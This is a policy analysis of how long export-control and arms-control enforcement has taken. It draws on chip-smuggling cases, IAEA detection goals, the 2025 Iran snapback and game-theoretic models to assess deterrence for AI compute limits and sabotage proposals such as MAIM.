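| Servers allegedly diverted to China | 2024–2025 | Not public | Charges, March 2026 | No penalty when the charges were announced | About 2 years to the charges | Unknown |

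Seagate's case was slow even though the sales were hardly secret. In August 2020, the Commerce Department extended its restrictions on Huawei to some foreign-made goods. Seagate's two main competitors stopped selling hard drives to Huawei, but Seagate believed the rule didn't cover its drives and sold Huawei more than seven million of them, worth about $1.1 billion. So the delay came mostly from establishing what the rule meant and negotiating a settlement. A compute limit would be open to similar disputes, such as whether two linked training runs count as one.

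The Commerce Department said the penalty was more than twice Seagate's estimated profit on the sales. A penalty of that size would make the offence unprofitable on average if the chance of having to pay it was above about one half. Seagate could pay in quarterly instalments over five years, so the last instalment was due almost eight years after the first offence.

Cadence illegally sold technology to China's National University of Defense Technology, which the US government had blacklisted in February 2015 because it believed the university's supercomputers supported simulations of nuclear explosions. Cadence reached a plea agreement more than four years after the first known subpoena, enough time for 10,000 H100s to complete more than 50 training runs of 29 days each. The penalty was about three times the roughly $45 million Cadence had earned from the illegal sales, but it recovered none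 of the technology.

The smuggling cases moved faster. Prosecutors in Texas said that Hao Global and its owner exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, using false paperwork to hide the shipments' contents. The owner pleaded guilty a year after the scheme began. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 per H100, $160 million would buy about 5,000 H100s, enough to reach 10²⁵ FLOP in around eight weeks.

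In the larger 2026 server case, prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with diverting servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. They alleged that this company had bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers. They did not charge Super Micro itself, and a court had not yet tested the charges.

These six cases are not a representative sample. Nobody can list the violations that escaped detection, and authorities rarely announce investigations they drop. Large companies may also be over-represented, because they have the records and the money for a big settlement.

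The apparent improvement in speed may also be misleading because a smuggling scheme that began in 2024 could appear in the table only if authorities acted on it within about two years. If another scheme from 2024 takes as long as Cadence's, it will become public around 2034. The older cases also involved established companies that could argue about the law, whereas people who put false labels on boxes have a weaker defence.

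### Quick measures that don't wait for the penalty

American authorities can act much faster when they don't have to prove an offence first. In the TSMC case, a research firm took apart a Huawei AI processor in 2024 and found a chip that TSMC had made. TSMC told the Commerce Department that October and stopped supplying Sophgo, the Chinese design company that had ordered matching chips. Sophgo denied having any business with Huawei.

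The department took about a month to order TSMC to stop sending certain advanced chips to Chinese customers, and about three months to put Sophgo on the Entity List, its main export blacklist. The investigation that could lead to a penalty for TSMC moved much more slowly. It was still under way in April 2025, when Reuters reported that the penalty might reach $1 billion or more.

| Measure | What it does | What authorities need first | Typical speed |
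|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure | Takes goods or money | Legal grounds to hold them, and access to them | Hours to days once agents find the goods |
| Temporary denial order | Bars a company from American exports for up to 180 days, renewable | Evidence of an imminent violation | Days to weeks |
| Entity List | Requires a licence, usually refused, to supply the company | Specific facts suggesting a threat to national security or foreign policy | Weeks to months |
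| Settlement | Imposes an agreed fine and often outside audits | An investigation and the company's consent | Years |
| Criminal trial | Can end in prison, fines and forfeiture | Proof beyond reasonable doubt | Years |

The speeds are rough estimates, and preparation may add considerable time. For example, agents can spend six months identifying a crate that takes an hour to seize.

The temporary denial order is probably the best model for a compute law. The Commerce Department can issue one without warning the company, which may then appeal. A similar order could forbid cloud providers and chipmakers from serving a suspected violator for a few weeks while investigators check the evidence. It would stop a training run on rented chips as soon as the provider complied, but it would not stop one in the developer's own data centre.

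A committee from several departments can add a company to the Entity List by majority vote, without hearing from it first, but can remove it only by unanimous vote. This rule favours action, much like the reversed vote in the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the company can't block the decision. But because the committee belongs to a single government, the company has no neutral body to complain to, and other countries may regard the listing as trade policy.

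Blacklisting is also easy to evade if the people behind a company can open another. In this case, it came too late to stop the chips Sophgo had ordered. In March 2025, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported that officials estimated TSMC had made more than two million processor chips that ended up with Huawei.

Seizure avoids that problem if agents reach the goods before export. In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged four people with sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Law enforcement disrupted two planned exports, one of computers containing H100s and one of newer H200 chips. By then, according to the charges, about 400 A100s had reached China. At 40% utilisation, those chips would take roughly 230 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP.

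## How long arms control responses have taken

In the export cases, one government was enforcing its own law. Under a treaty, the accused may be a government, and the other governments have to agree on what it did before they can act together. Nuclear inspectors have a written standard for how quickly they should detect a violation, but there is no comparable standard for how quickly governments should respond.

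### How quickly inspectors should notice missing material

The IAEA's 2001 safeguards glossary sets three goals for how quickly to detect a diversion of nuclear material. The goals roughly match the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb.

| Material | Time to make the bomb parts | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
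| The same materials in other forms, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium, and thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

The goals apply to the sudden removal of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might make one bomb (8 kilograms for plutonium). The IAEA accepts longer detection times in countries where it has concluded there is no undeclared nuclear activity.

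A state that had prepared everything else could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in 10 days, almost three weeks before the end of the one-month goal for detection. It would then still have to assemble the bomb, but none of the detection goals sets aside time for a response.

Setting a goal also does not guarantee inspectors access. *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (News, 2026) reports that the IAEA withdrew its inspectors from Iran by the end of June 2025, after military attacks began. On 27 October 2026, it was still asking for access to verify 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The goal for that material is one month, and almost 16 months had passed since the withdrawal.

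A compute agreement could base its inspection deadline on the time a violator needs to turn chips into a forbidden model, and define its significant quantity as a number of chips. At the speed assumed earlier, about 960 H100s reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 days, and about 9,600 reach 10²⁵. If that many working chips went missing, inspectors would have a month to find them, less the time it takes to stop a run. If the violator also had a copy of the model saved on day 20 of a 29-day run, inspectors would have only nine days.

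When the worry is that a follower will overtake a paused rival, the goal would instead depend on the catch-up time minus the implementation delay. Either way, the numbers would need frequent revision, unlike the conversion times, which are the same in the IAEA's 2022 glossary as in the 2001 edition.

The nuclear standard for false alarms would not transfer well to AI compute monitoring. The IAEA usually accepts a false-alarm probability of up to 5% when it checks a facility's accounts. With daily tests on 1,000 clusters, a 5% rate would produce about 50 false alarms a day.

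### From first evidence to first sanction

The table covers four well-known cases. The dates given for findings, referrals and UN sanctions are when the responsible bodies made their decisions. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet (later Russian) ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) administers the Chemical Weapons Convention.

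| Case | First evidence | Formal finding | Referral | First sanction | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea's nuclear programme | Mid-1992: samples contradict its declaration | 1 April 1993, by the IAEA's board | April 1993, to the Security Council | 14 October 2006, by the UN | Plutonium freeze from 1994 to 2002, before any UN sanctions; bomb tests from 2006 |
| Iran's nuclear programme | August 2002: exiles reveal two secret sites | 24 September 2005, by the IAEA's board | 4 February 2006, to the Security Council | 23 December 2006, by the UN | Partial suspension from late 2003 to 2005, before any UN sanctions; new limits from January 2014 |
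| Russia and the INF Treaty | By 2013: the US raises suspect missile tests with Russia | July 2014, by the US alone | No outside body to refer it to | December 2017: US export restrictions on two companies | None before the US withdrawal took effect on 2 August 2019 |
| Syria and the Chemical Weapons Convention | April 2014: reports of chlorine attacks | August 2016, by a joint UN–OPCW inquiry | August 2016, to the Security Council | January 2017, by the US; April 2021, by the OPCW | Attacks continued until at least April 2018 |

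The UN first imposed sanctions over North Korea's nuclear programme more than 13 years after the finding of a violation. For Iran, the delay was 15 months, long enough for 10,000 H100s to complete 15 training runs of 29 days each.

These cases are famous partly because they went badly, so they probably overstate the usual delay. When South Korea admitted to small undeclared nuclear experiments in August 2004, the IAEA's board had decided by the end of November not to take the matter further. But South Korea cooperated, and nobody had to agree on a sanction.

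### Why the responses took so long

Gathering evidence caused little of the delay in North Korea's case. North Korea had declared that it separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion, but samples suggested it had done so several times. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and the IAEA's board reached its finding within weeks.

UN sanctions on North Korea were slow because China opposed them and the United States chose to negotiate. A 1994 agreement offered North Korea fuel and new reactors in return for freezing its nuclear program. The agreement collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium, and more talks followed. The Security Council imposed sanctions in October 2006, five days after North Korea tested a nuclear bomb.

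The IAEA's board deliberately delayed finding Iran in breach. By November 2003 inspectors had described years of undeclared nuclear work, but Britain, France and Germany had just persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment. The board made the finding only after Iran resumed some of the suspended work in August 2005. Russia and China, which had commercial ties with Iran, then wanted more time for talks, and weaker measures.

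The INF case depended on secret intelligence. The United States did not publicly identify the missile until late 2017, and Russia denied that its range broke the treaty while accusing the United States of violating it too. The United States had reasons to wait, since leaving the treaty would free Russia to deploy the missile openly and might alarm European allies. NATO's members jointly declared Russia in violation in December 2018. The treaty then required six months' notice for withdrawal.

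In Syria, the OPCW's early missions could establish whether chemical weapons had been used but had no mandate to say who used them. The Security Council created a joint inquiry to do that in August 2015, and a year later the inquiry blamed Syrian forces for two attacks. Russia, which was fighting on Syria's side, joined China in vetoing UN sanctions in February 2017 and ended the inquiry that November. In 2018 the OPCW's members gave the organisation its own power to identify those responsible. Three years later they imposed a mild penalty for the use of chemical weapons by suspending Syria's voting rights.

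Governments moved much faster when they used or threatened force. After a sarin attack near Damascus on 21 August 2013, the United States threatened air strikes. By 14 September it had agreed with Russia on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons, and Syria was joining the Chemical Weapons Convention. Most of the declared stockpile had left the country by June 2014, but chlorine attacks had already begun. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base three days after another sarin attack in April 2017, but a deadly chemical attack followed a year later.

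### What delay bought

Some of the delay was useful. The 1994 agreement stopped a North Korean reactor that could make roughly one bomb's worth of plutonium a year, and the reactor stayed off for eight years. Iran's suspension kept its centrifuges largely idle during the talks. Early sanctions might have ended both arrangements and the inspections.

The violators also advanced their programs during these delays. North Korea pursued enrichment in secret. Hassan Rouhani, Iran's chief negotiator from 2003 to 2005, later said that Iran had installed equipment at a uranium plant in Isfahan during the talks. In the INF case there was no freeze, and Russia had begun deploying the missile by the time the United States imposed its first restrictions.

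Taking time to negotiate did the least harm when the forbidden activity stopped during the talks and inspectors could confirm that it had. A compute agreement could achieve the same by requiring the chips to be turned off before negotiations begin.

### How the snapback clause works

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers was meant to remove the veto from one stage of this process. Security Council Resolution 2231 lifted the UN sanctions imposed between 2006 and 2010 but included a "snapback" clause for restoring them. The clause has four steps, according to the text published by the United Nations.

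1. A participant in the deal notifies the Council of "significant non-performance" by another.
2. The Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member has proposed one after 10 days, the Council's president must do so.
3. If the Council doesn't adopt that resolution, the old sanctions apply again from midnight GMT after the thirtieth day.
4. If the notifying state reports within the 30 days that the parties have settled the issue, the sanctions stay lifted.

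Under the snapback clause of the Iran nuclear deal, a permanent member of the Security Council that wants the sanctions back can veto the resolution to keep them lifted. Iran's allies can veto it too, but that would only restore the sanctions. The clause also protects contracts signed before snapback if they complied with the rules, so part of the economic effect comes later.

The resolution was due to end on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect, unless snapback happened first. A violator that could delay snapback until then would escape the clause.

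### What happened in 2025

Britain, France and Germany notified the Council on 28 August 2025. Arms Control Association's *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran* reports that they called Iran's violations "clear and deliberate" and raised concerns about sites no longer being monitored. They offered to extend the October deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its duties to the IAEA and dealt with its highly enriched uranium. They said Iran did not engage seriously with the offer.

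On 19 September the UN Security Council voted on whether to keep sanctions on Iran lifted. Mishra (2025) reports in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* that only Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan voted in favour, five short of the nine votes required, so the resolution failed without a veto. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the sanctions by six months received the same four votes, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The sanctions returned at 8 p.m. New York time on 27 September.

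The clause worked as its drafters intended, and 30 days is extremely fast compared with the other cases in the table. But a 29-day training run that began on the day of the notification would still have finished before the 30 days were up.

The decision to use the clause took far longer. Iran first openly exceeded the deal's limits in July 2019, a year after the United States left, and the sanctions came more than six years later. The Europeans had reasons to hold back, since they could use the threat only once and Resolution 2231 recorded Iran's statement that it would treat snapback as grounds to stop complying. The expiry date finally forced a choice, because a notification after about mid-September 2025 would have come too late.

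### Why Russia and China say it never happened

Russia argues that Britain, France, Germany and the United States lost the right to trigger snapback by breaking the Iran nuclear deal, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions*. China blames the American withdrawal for the crisis. Iran says the Europeans skipped the deal's dispute procedure before they went to the Council (bne IntelliNews, *EU and UK reimpose nuclear sanctions on Iran following snapback mechanism activation*).

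The United States tried to trigger snapback in 2020, two years after leaving the deal. According to a statement quoted in Iran International's *E3 says Iran left no choice but to reimpose UN sanctions*, thirteen Council members called that attempt invalid and UN officials declined to restore the sanctions. In 2025, UN officials confirmed that the sanctions were back. Even an "automatic" clause took effect only when others recognised the notification as valid.

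The restored UN sanctions on Iran have no expiry date if the European notification was valid, but if it wasn't, resolution 2231 and all its restrictions ended on 18 October 2025. Iran repeated its view that the resolution has expired in a letter of 2 December 2026, which Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231* describes. A compute agreement with a similar clause would need to name the office that decides whether a notification is valid before the first dispute arises.

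### How far states have applied the sanctions

The EU and Britain reimposed their own measures within days. The restored UN sanctions freeze Iranian assets abroad, ban arms deals and penalise ballistic missile development. Russia and China don't accept that the UN sanctions exist. At a Council meeting in September 2026, Britain accused Russia of helping Iran evade them.

It is hard to tell how well other countries comply with the sanctions, because the bodies meant to monitor compliance have never worked. The UN Security Council's sanctions committee has no chair and had not met in the year since snapback restored it, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. China and Russia rejected eight candidates for the expert panel meant to monitor the sanctions. On 17 September 2026 they vetoed the extension of its mandate, according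 to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026).

Under snapback, as under the World Trade Organization's rules, a veto could not block sanctions but could still block appointments. The United States is now pushing for a new body to monitor the sanctions (Massoud, 2026, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*). *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (NDTV, 2026) mentions one possibility, a team run by willing governments, like the one that replaced the UN's North Korea panel after a Russian veto in 2024.

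The ordinary route, referral to the Security Council by the IAEA's board, was even slower. The board found Iran in breach of its safeguards duties in June 2025 but did not vote to refer the case until 15 months later, in September 2026. By then a referral was largely symbolic, because Russia and China could veto any new sanctions.

The effect of the restored sanctions alone is unclear, because Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, before snapback, and a new war began in February 2026. Iran had closed most of its sites to inspectors before the sanctions returned, and it hasn't reopened them.

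### How far the comparison with compute holds

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is optimistic about detection. He examined three kinds of nuclear agreement and found no known major failure in the strongest verification system of each kind. Earlier, weaker systems had repeatedly missed secret facilities, and governments tightened the rules after Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections. Baker concludes that the main problems of verifying limits on AI chips could become as manageable as those of nuclear arms control if there are secure ways to check chips without exposing their owners' secrets, and if governments start early with a modest system they can expand later.

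His record counts detections, so it provides little information about what follows them. He rates the INF system among the three strongest, yet Russia kept its missile after it was detected. Good verification may be achievable for compute and still not shorten the delays in the table.

In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Uppsala University, June 2026), Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari compared 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspect each other in 95% of cases. Treaties with more than two parties use an institution's inspectors 47% of the time, and those institutions rely on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. The three researchers therefore want a new AI inspectorate that monitors continuously, with on-site inspections as a backstop.

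The analysis also proposes that unusual computing activity automatically trigger a challenge inspection, because states tend not to accuse a violator that has a powerful protector. This would help with states' reluctance to accuse, but it wouldn't have done much for Syria's victims, since investigators there did reach a finding and the veto came afterwards. The analysis came out of a two-day research event and classifies treaty provisions, so it can't show which kind of inspection leads to a faster response.

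Arms control has dealt with dual-use technologies before, although dual use is the difference people mention most between AI chips and weapons. Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast sarin, which has no civilian use, with a cluster of chips that can train both medical models and cyberweapons. But chlorine purifies drinking water, and Syria used it as a weapon. Uranium enrichment is also dual-use, and the Iran deal dealt with that through a numerical limit, as a compute threshold would. It capped enrichment at 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% a bomb needs, although the same centrifuges can produce either.

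Dual use slows down finding a violation because owners have other secrets to protect. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes a loop in which fear of spying makes states restrict access, the restrictions leave doubt, and the doubt leads the other side to demand more access. Daley notes that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a full nuclear test ban and the United States asked for seven. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

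The comparison is weakest on timing. Nuclear and missile programmes last for years, so a response that comes four years late may still be able to stop them. A training run can be over in weeks, and Daley writes that a system which detects it only after somebody has copied the model "provides information, not a warning". He wants checks during training and consequences agreed in advance, such as extra inspections or a suspension of market access. A hidden data centre is more like a reactor, because it remains in place after the first training run and a slow response could still prevent later ones.

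Sanctions may be easier to impose in some cases where the violator is a private company. The violator was a state in all four historical cases, but companies own most AI chips, and they depend on suppliers, customers and a government that can cut off their electricity. If that government wants to help, the three months that American authorities took to blacklist Sophgo are a better guide to how long a response would take than the 13 years in North Korea's case. If the government is protecting the company or secretly ordered the violation, the case would be more like Syria's, where the finding was public but a protector blocked the response.

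## Whether the threatened sanction would be carried out

A threat is credible if whoever made it would still prefer to carry it out once the violation has happened. In the history of arms control, governments often knew about a violation for years before they responded in a way that involved much expense or risk to themselves. A government planning to break a compute limit can study that history, and may well doubt that others would cut off trade, restart a dangerous race or attack a data centre over one training run.

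### The basic condition

As the formula in the discussion of Iklé implied, cheating doesn't pay if the expected loss exceeds the expected gain. That sets a minimum for q, the combined chance that a finding arrives in time and that governments then act on it:

q > G ÷ (G + L)

G is again the violator's gain if they don't act, and L its loss if they do.

Suppose a company would gain $300 million from a forbidden run if it avoided the sanction, and lose $200 million overall if it didn't. Deterrence then requires q, the probability that the sanction is carried out, to be above 60%. If inspectors reach a finding in time in 80% of cases but the government acts on only half of those findings, q is 40% and the company expects to gain $100 million. If the government acts on 80% of the findings, q is 64% and the company expects to lose $20 million.

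The government could also leave q at 40% and raise the penalty above $450 million. In the formula, a higher penalty can always make up for a lower chance of punishment, but research on crime suggests that people don't behave that way.

### What research on crime can and can't show

In a review of deterrence studies, the American research firm NSI (2024) ranks the likelihood of punishment as the strongest influence on behaviour, followed by its speed and then its severity. The US National Institute of Justice likewise concludes that the chance of getting caught deters people far more than the punishment does. It finds no evidence that harsher prison conditions make offenders less likely to reoffend, and some evidence that prison makes them more likely to.

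Theory gives no clear prediction about speed. Someone facing a fine always gains by delaying it, whereas someone facing prison may want to get it over with.

These findings favour reliable, moderate penalties over severe ones that nobody expects to be imposed. But they come from studies of large numbers of people, who often act on impulse. Only a few governments could attempt a breakout, and they would have months to plan, so they might take a severe penalty more seriously than a burglar does. Studies of severity also tend to compare one prison term with a longer one, which reveals little about the difference between a warning letter and the loss of all new AI chips.

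A more important difference is that police and judges rarely suffer when they punish a burglar. In crime research, certainty of punishment mostly means the chance of getting caught, because courts usually punish the people they convict. But the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk showed that a government can be fairly sure others will notice its violation and still expect a response it can tolerate.

### What each side gains by cheating

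Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* uses a game to test whether a threat to resume AI development could sustain a pause. A leader and a follower each choose whether to pause or advance in secret. The scores below are in arbitrary units and exclude the cost of monitoring.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | Both get 2.5 | Leader gets 0.6, follower gets 3.2 |
| Leader advances | Leader gets 3.2, follower gets 0.6 | Both get 1.0 |

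Each score counts survival as 1 and strategic control over the other country as 4, then subtracts the burden of the chosen policy, which is 0.8 for development and 0.2 for pausing. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything of value is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. A successful breakout wins full control, so it is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. In an open race, each country expects half the control, so its score is 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0.

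Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Both therefore advance and get a payoff of 1.0 each, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

Monitoring helps only if the leader would really restart after a violation is found. By then the leader can no longer get the payoff of 2.5, and must choose between restarting, which yields 1.0, and continuing to wait, which yields 0.6. In Gan's test, restarting is credible if the control the leader expects to recover, after allowing for the chance of catastrophe, is worth more than the extra cost and danger of racing. The expected control is worth 2, and a 0.6 chance of avoiding catastrophe reduces that to 1.2. Racing costs 0.6 more than waiting. It also raises the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, which adds a loss of 0.2 because survival is worth 1. The total is 0.8, so the leader would restart,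 but by a margin of only 0.4. If control were worth 2.6 instead of 4, the leader would keep waiting.

### How much monitoring deters a breakout

A follower that breaks out gains 0.7 over complying if the leader doesn't catch it in time. If the leader does, the follower ends up in the race and loses 1.5. By the basic condition, deterrence needs the chance of a timely finding to be at least 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 1.5), or about 32%.

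This looks like an exception to Iklé's rule that restoring the balance doesn't deter cheating. Restarting only restores the balance, but it deters the follower here because the follower would lose an agreement it values much more than the race. If the follower cared little for the agreement, Iklé's objection would apply in full.

Gan assumes that findings arrive at random, at an average rate of m a month. Deterrence then requires

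m ≥ ξ ÷ w

where w is the response window in months and ξ measures how tempting a breakout is. With these scores, ξ is the natural logarithm of (3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0), or about 0.383. With a 12-month window, the two countries need about 0.032 findings a month, which means an average wait of 31 months for a finding. That is enough to give the required 32% chance of one within the first year.

A follower that tried to cheat anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. The 32% chance of failure is only enough to make a calculating follower indifferent between cheating and complying, and it gives a leader little protection against a rival that miscalculates.

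More monitoring would help, up to the point where it costs more than the agreement is worth. Each country gains 1.5 from a pause compared with a race, and monitoring that produces m findings a month costs each of them 27m. They will therefore accept at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.056, findings a month. At that rate, the chance that a breakout goes 12 months without a finding is e^(−0.056 × 12), or about 51%. Cutting that chance to 10% would take 0.19 findings a month and cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the pause.

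The result also depends on how much the two countries value control. If control is worth 8 instead of 4, the required chance of a timely finding is 50% under the same formulas.

### What a slow response costs

With the most monitoring both sides will agree to, deterrence requires a response window of at least 6.89 months. The catch-up time shrinks as the pause goes on, so the window eventually becomes too short. For a planned 36-month pause, the table shows the last month in which the agreement can still hold.

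| Cost of monitoring | Leader restarts at once | Restart takes one month | Restart takes two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| Baseline | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Twice the baseline | Never | Never | Never |

In the baseline case, each month of implementation delay shortens the agreement by about four months. The catch-up time is falling by only about a quarter of a month each month, so the agreement has to end roughly four months sooner to win back one month of response time. (The 31.8 is a limit of a different kind. After that date, the scheduled end of the pause comes before the follower could catch up.)

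Two months is a short time for governments to agree on anything serious. They could perhaps restart their own laboratories that quickly, since a restart doesn't need an ally's vote, but only if they had kept staff and chips ready throughout the pause.

Unequal prospects can also shorten the agreement. If the leader expects to win 55% of the control in an open race and the follower 45%, the last date falls from month 18.9 to month 10.8. The follower gains less from cooperating, so it is more tempted to break out and will pay less for monitoring.

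### When the race is too dangerous to threaten

These scores use lower catastrophe risks than the scenario on which Gan based the rest of the model. In that scenario, an open race that begins at the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. By restarting, the leader would recover control worth only 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, less than the 0.6 it would lose by resuming development, even before counting any extra danger. The leader would therefore rather let the follower win than join such a race. The follower can work this out, so no amount of monitoring deters it.

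Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable. In Gan's calculation, the threat to restart the race therefore becomes credible after 6.1 months, and the agreement can then hold until month 10.4. During the first six months, the countries would need another threat, such as trade sanctions, that doesn't involve the race they fear most.

The agreement also fails if an open race is much safer. If the race carries a 28% risk, the threat is credible from the first day, but the countries gain so little by pausing that they will pay for monitoring only until month 0.1.

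### What the game leaves out

Gan chose the scores as illustrations and writes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, so the dates aren't forecasts. Gan also assumes that governments care only about average outcomes, that a country can't abandon a breakout once it has begun, and that both governments know the scores. Even when the agreement can hold, mutual racing remains a stable outcome, so if each government expects the other to cheat, both may cheat.

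The most generous assumption is that every finding is true and public. If a mistaken restart sets off a race that nobody wanted, the leader loses 1.5 by acting on a false finding and 0.4 by ignoring a true one. It should therefore restart only if it is at least 79% sure that the finding is true (1.5 ÷ 1.9). In the earlier example of 1,000 clusters, a case reached that certainty only after a third test, and each test uses up part of the window.

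Gan points out that some omissions make the game too pessimistic. For example, it leaves out that governments have more to lose by cheating once if they expect to renew an agreement many times.

### Why governments hold back

A restart at least gives the leader something it wants. With most sanctions, the government that imposes them loses money or influence, and others share the benefit. A country that stops selling chips to a violator loses the sales, while every member of the agreement gains if the violator backs down. Each member would therefore prefer that another member impose sanctions first.

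The violator may also retaliate. In September 2025 the US Commerce Department extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed ones, closing a loophole that let violators evade the list by setting up new firms. In October China announced broad export controls on rare earths, minerals that chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. In November, after each government found that damaging the other's industry also hurt itself, the two suspended both measures for a year.

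Countries are less likely to carry out a sanction if they depend on the violator. If a country's hospitals and banks run on a foreign developer's models, cutting off that developer would interrupt their work. A coalition would find it even harder to punish the place that makes its chips. A violator that expects a dispute might sell its models cheaply abroad to create this dependence.

As Iklé foresaw, a government may also hold back from a sanction because it wants something else from the violator. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 over its nuclear programme. After the Soviet Union invaded neighbouring Afghanistan, the United States wanted Pakistan's help, and in 1981 it waived the sanction and offered a large aid package. Hope of a settlement also discourages sanctions, because a government that imposes one gives up a bargaining chip.

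In the model in Drezner (1998), *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, a government that expects frequent conflicts with another is more willing to sanction it, even if the sanctions also do the sanctioning government some harm. But the target expects those conflicts too, and is less willing to concede because any concession may weaken it in the next dispute. This suggests that sanctions over compute between the United States and China would be fairly likely but not very effective. Between allies, governments would hesitate longer before imposing sanctions, but the target would have more reason to give in.

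### Threats that leave no sanction to count

The record of imposed sanctions is discouraging, but it leaves out the cases in which the threat was enough. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, argues that a government which would rather concede than suffer sanctions has reason to concede before they begin. Most successes should therefore come from threats alone. A count of imposed sanctions covers mainly targets that had already decided they could bear them.

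*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) finds that American sanctions have deterred states from starting nuclear weapons programmes since Congress passed laws in the late 1970s that made the threat credible. They have failed to halt programmes already under way. Miller bases this on statistics covering 1950 to 2000 and on studies of South Korea and Taiwan, both of which depended heavily on the United States. The states that went ahead were mostly isolated and had less to lose.

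Judging sanctions only by the cases where they were imposed can be misleading. Suppose 50 governments consider a forbidden programme and the threat of sanctions stops 40 of them. The other ten go ahead and are sanctioned, and one of them then gives up. Sanctions appear to have failed in nine cases out of ten, although the policy stopped 41 of the 50 programmes.

A government that gave up on nuclear weapons because of a threat looks much like one that was never interested in them. Miller's statistics can reduce that uncertainty but not remove it, and few states have seriously pursued nuclear weapons.

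Miller's finding implies that a threat to withhold chips would work best against countries and companies that have to buy them abroad and have not yet built up a stock. It would work less well against China, because China is developing its own chip industry. American export controls give China more reason to do so, which weakens any later threat to withhold chips.

### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a threat called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If a state makes an aggressive bid to dominate others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. This requires neither a treaty nor a trade embargo. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could retaliate after an attack, but under MAIM the rivals act first.

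Rivals would follow an escalation ladder, starting with covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, then moving to open cyberattacks and then to physical attacks on data centres. The next step would be wider hostilities. The plan also calls for rivals to tell each other what they would not tolerate, and for developers to build data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer civilians.

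The threat is more believable than most sanctions because each state would carry it out to protect itself, rather than out of duty, and because the targets are vulnerable. According to *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), the leading projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily, and most laboratories have lax security. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists as another advantage that mutual deterrence slows both sides down, whereas a race speeds both up.

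In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that a state which gives up its project voluntarily loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged (quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja). The state therefore has little to lose by trying, and the loss L in the basic condition is little more than the money wasted on the attempt. If that money is a tenth of the possible gain, sabotage must succeed more than 91% of the time to deter.

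MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that sabotage can be so reliable. Developers watch their training runs closely and can restore the last good copy of the model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In exercises where players represented the United States and China, the two sides often slowed each other's projects through sabotage, but neither stopped the other's. There were few such exercises, and the results depended heavily on the players' guesses about sabotage.

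Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. They argue that the rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research. If it kept going after several warnings and minor attacks, everyone would know what it intended. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a way to gain time and information, but it partly concedes the point about deterrence.

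### Disputes over detection and red lines

A state can't sabotage an AI project it hasn't noticed. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that counting chips and data centres may miss the advances that matter, such as better algorithms. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025. A state could also attack a harmless project. If China bought chips for an ordinary national cloud service, American officials might mistake the purchase for a bid for superintelligence and attack.

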